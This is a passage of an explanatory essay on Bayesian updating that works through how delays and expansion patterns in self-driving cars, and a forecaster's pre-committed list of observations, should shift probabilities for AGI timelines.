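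The answer depends heavily on how much time X would add. If X added only two years, a ten-year wait would give a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raise the probability of X to 0.24. A small obstacle is hard to detect this way, but it would also matter less to an AGI timeline.

Level 5 cars don't exist yet, so the forecaster knows only the minimum time they will take. If she thinks that, without X, there was an 85 per cent chance of no Level 5 car by the end of 2026, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1/0.85, or 1.18, and her probability for X can't rise above 0.23. That limit will rise if there are still no Level 5 cars years after the known causes should have stopped delaying them.

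The pattern of expansion can be evidence about X even when the length of the delay is not. If every new city took as long to open as the first, regardless of the software and chips, that would suggest that cars need slow local practice which better methods can't replace. If this pattern had a 60 per cent chance with X and a 15 per cent chance without it, seeing it would give a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the probability of X from 0.20 to 0.50. Waymo did nearly the opposite, opening four metropolitan areas in a single day. If such fast expansion had a 20 per cent chance with X and a 60 per cent chance without it, the probability of X would fall from 0.20 to 0.08.

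She has to choose the pattern before she looks. Suppose she would have accepted any of five patterns as a sign of X, each had a 15 per cent chance of turning up without X, and X makes only one of them more likely. The chance of finding at least one is then 79 per cent with X and 56 per cent without it, so the likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.4.

Since an obstacle to driving might not delay AGI, the last step is to multiply the probability of X by the chance that X would also delay AGI. If that chance is 30 per cent, raising the probability of X from 0.20 to 0.23 raises the probability of an obstacle to AGI from 0.06 to 0.07. If her chance of AGI by some date is 40 per cent without that obstacle and 10 per cent with it, the delay in self-driving cars lowers her forecast from 38.2 to 37.9 per cent. The forecaster who raised the probability of X to 0.71 would lower her forecast to 34 per cent,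 or to 19 per cent if she skipped this last step.

### Sanders's tests

In 2023 Christiano asked Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to forecast human-level self-driving and explain how that forecast related to their AGI forecast. He wrote that if they thought human-level self-driving was likely within ten years, driving was a strange reason to doubt AGI within 20, and if they thought it unlikely, other people would know how to react when it did or didn't happen. Sanders replied with a list of possible observations, all but one with a date of 2030, and how each would affect his AGI forecast.

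| Observation | Effect on Sanders's forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations | Lower | Waymo's cars still drive into construction zones |
| Taxis are widespread in the US, but personal self-driving cars, and taxis in the rest of the world, are rare | None | Waymo serves parts of 15 US markets, and Tesla still promises its customers unsupervised driving |
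| Cars are superhuman on many measures, not only crash rates | Higher | Waymo's cars probably crash less on city streets, but need remote help about four times per 100 rides in California |
| Cars quickly learn new areas with new signs or rules, and spread rapidly across all countries | Much higher | Waymo expands quickly in the US, but maps each area before it opens |
| Most cars and trucks are not self-driving by 2043 | Much lower | Too early to judge |

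In 2023 Sanders was also more than 99 per cent sure that a tourist in a random city would drive better than a self-driving car, and he gave a 75 per cent chance that this would still be true in 2030. Waymo's success in new cities doesn't settle the question, since its cars have detailed lane maps and staff to call, which a tourist lacks.

As of December 2026, the cars are closest to the result that would leave his forecast unchanged. If they still can't handle construction zones by 2030, two rows of his list will both be true, and they call for different updates. He didn't define "struggle" or "widely deployed", or give the size of any update, so two people could apply his list to the same cars and reach different forecasts.

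A forecaster who uses the list can avoid double counting by making the outcomes mutually exclusive and giving each a probability. Suppose she gives AGI by 2043 a 20 per cent chance. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the taxis still struggle with rare situations in 2030, which would lower her forecast to 15 per cent. She gives a 35 per cent chance to the result that would leave her forecast unchanged, and the remaining 15 per cent to cars that quickly learn to drive in new countries. For the probability-weighted average to stay at 20 per cent, she must raise her forecast to about 37 per cent if those cars appear.

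She also needs to commit to a definition of "quickly" in advance. It might be fewer than one remote intervention per 1,000 rides, within three months of opening, in a country where the company had never driven.
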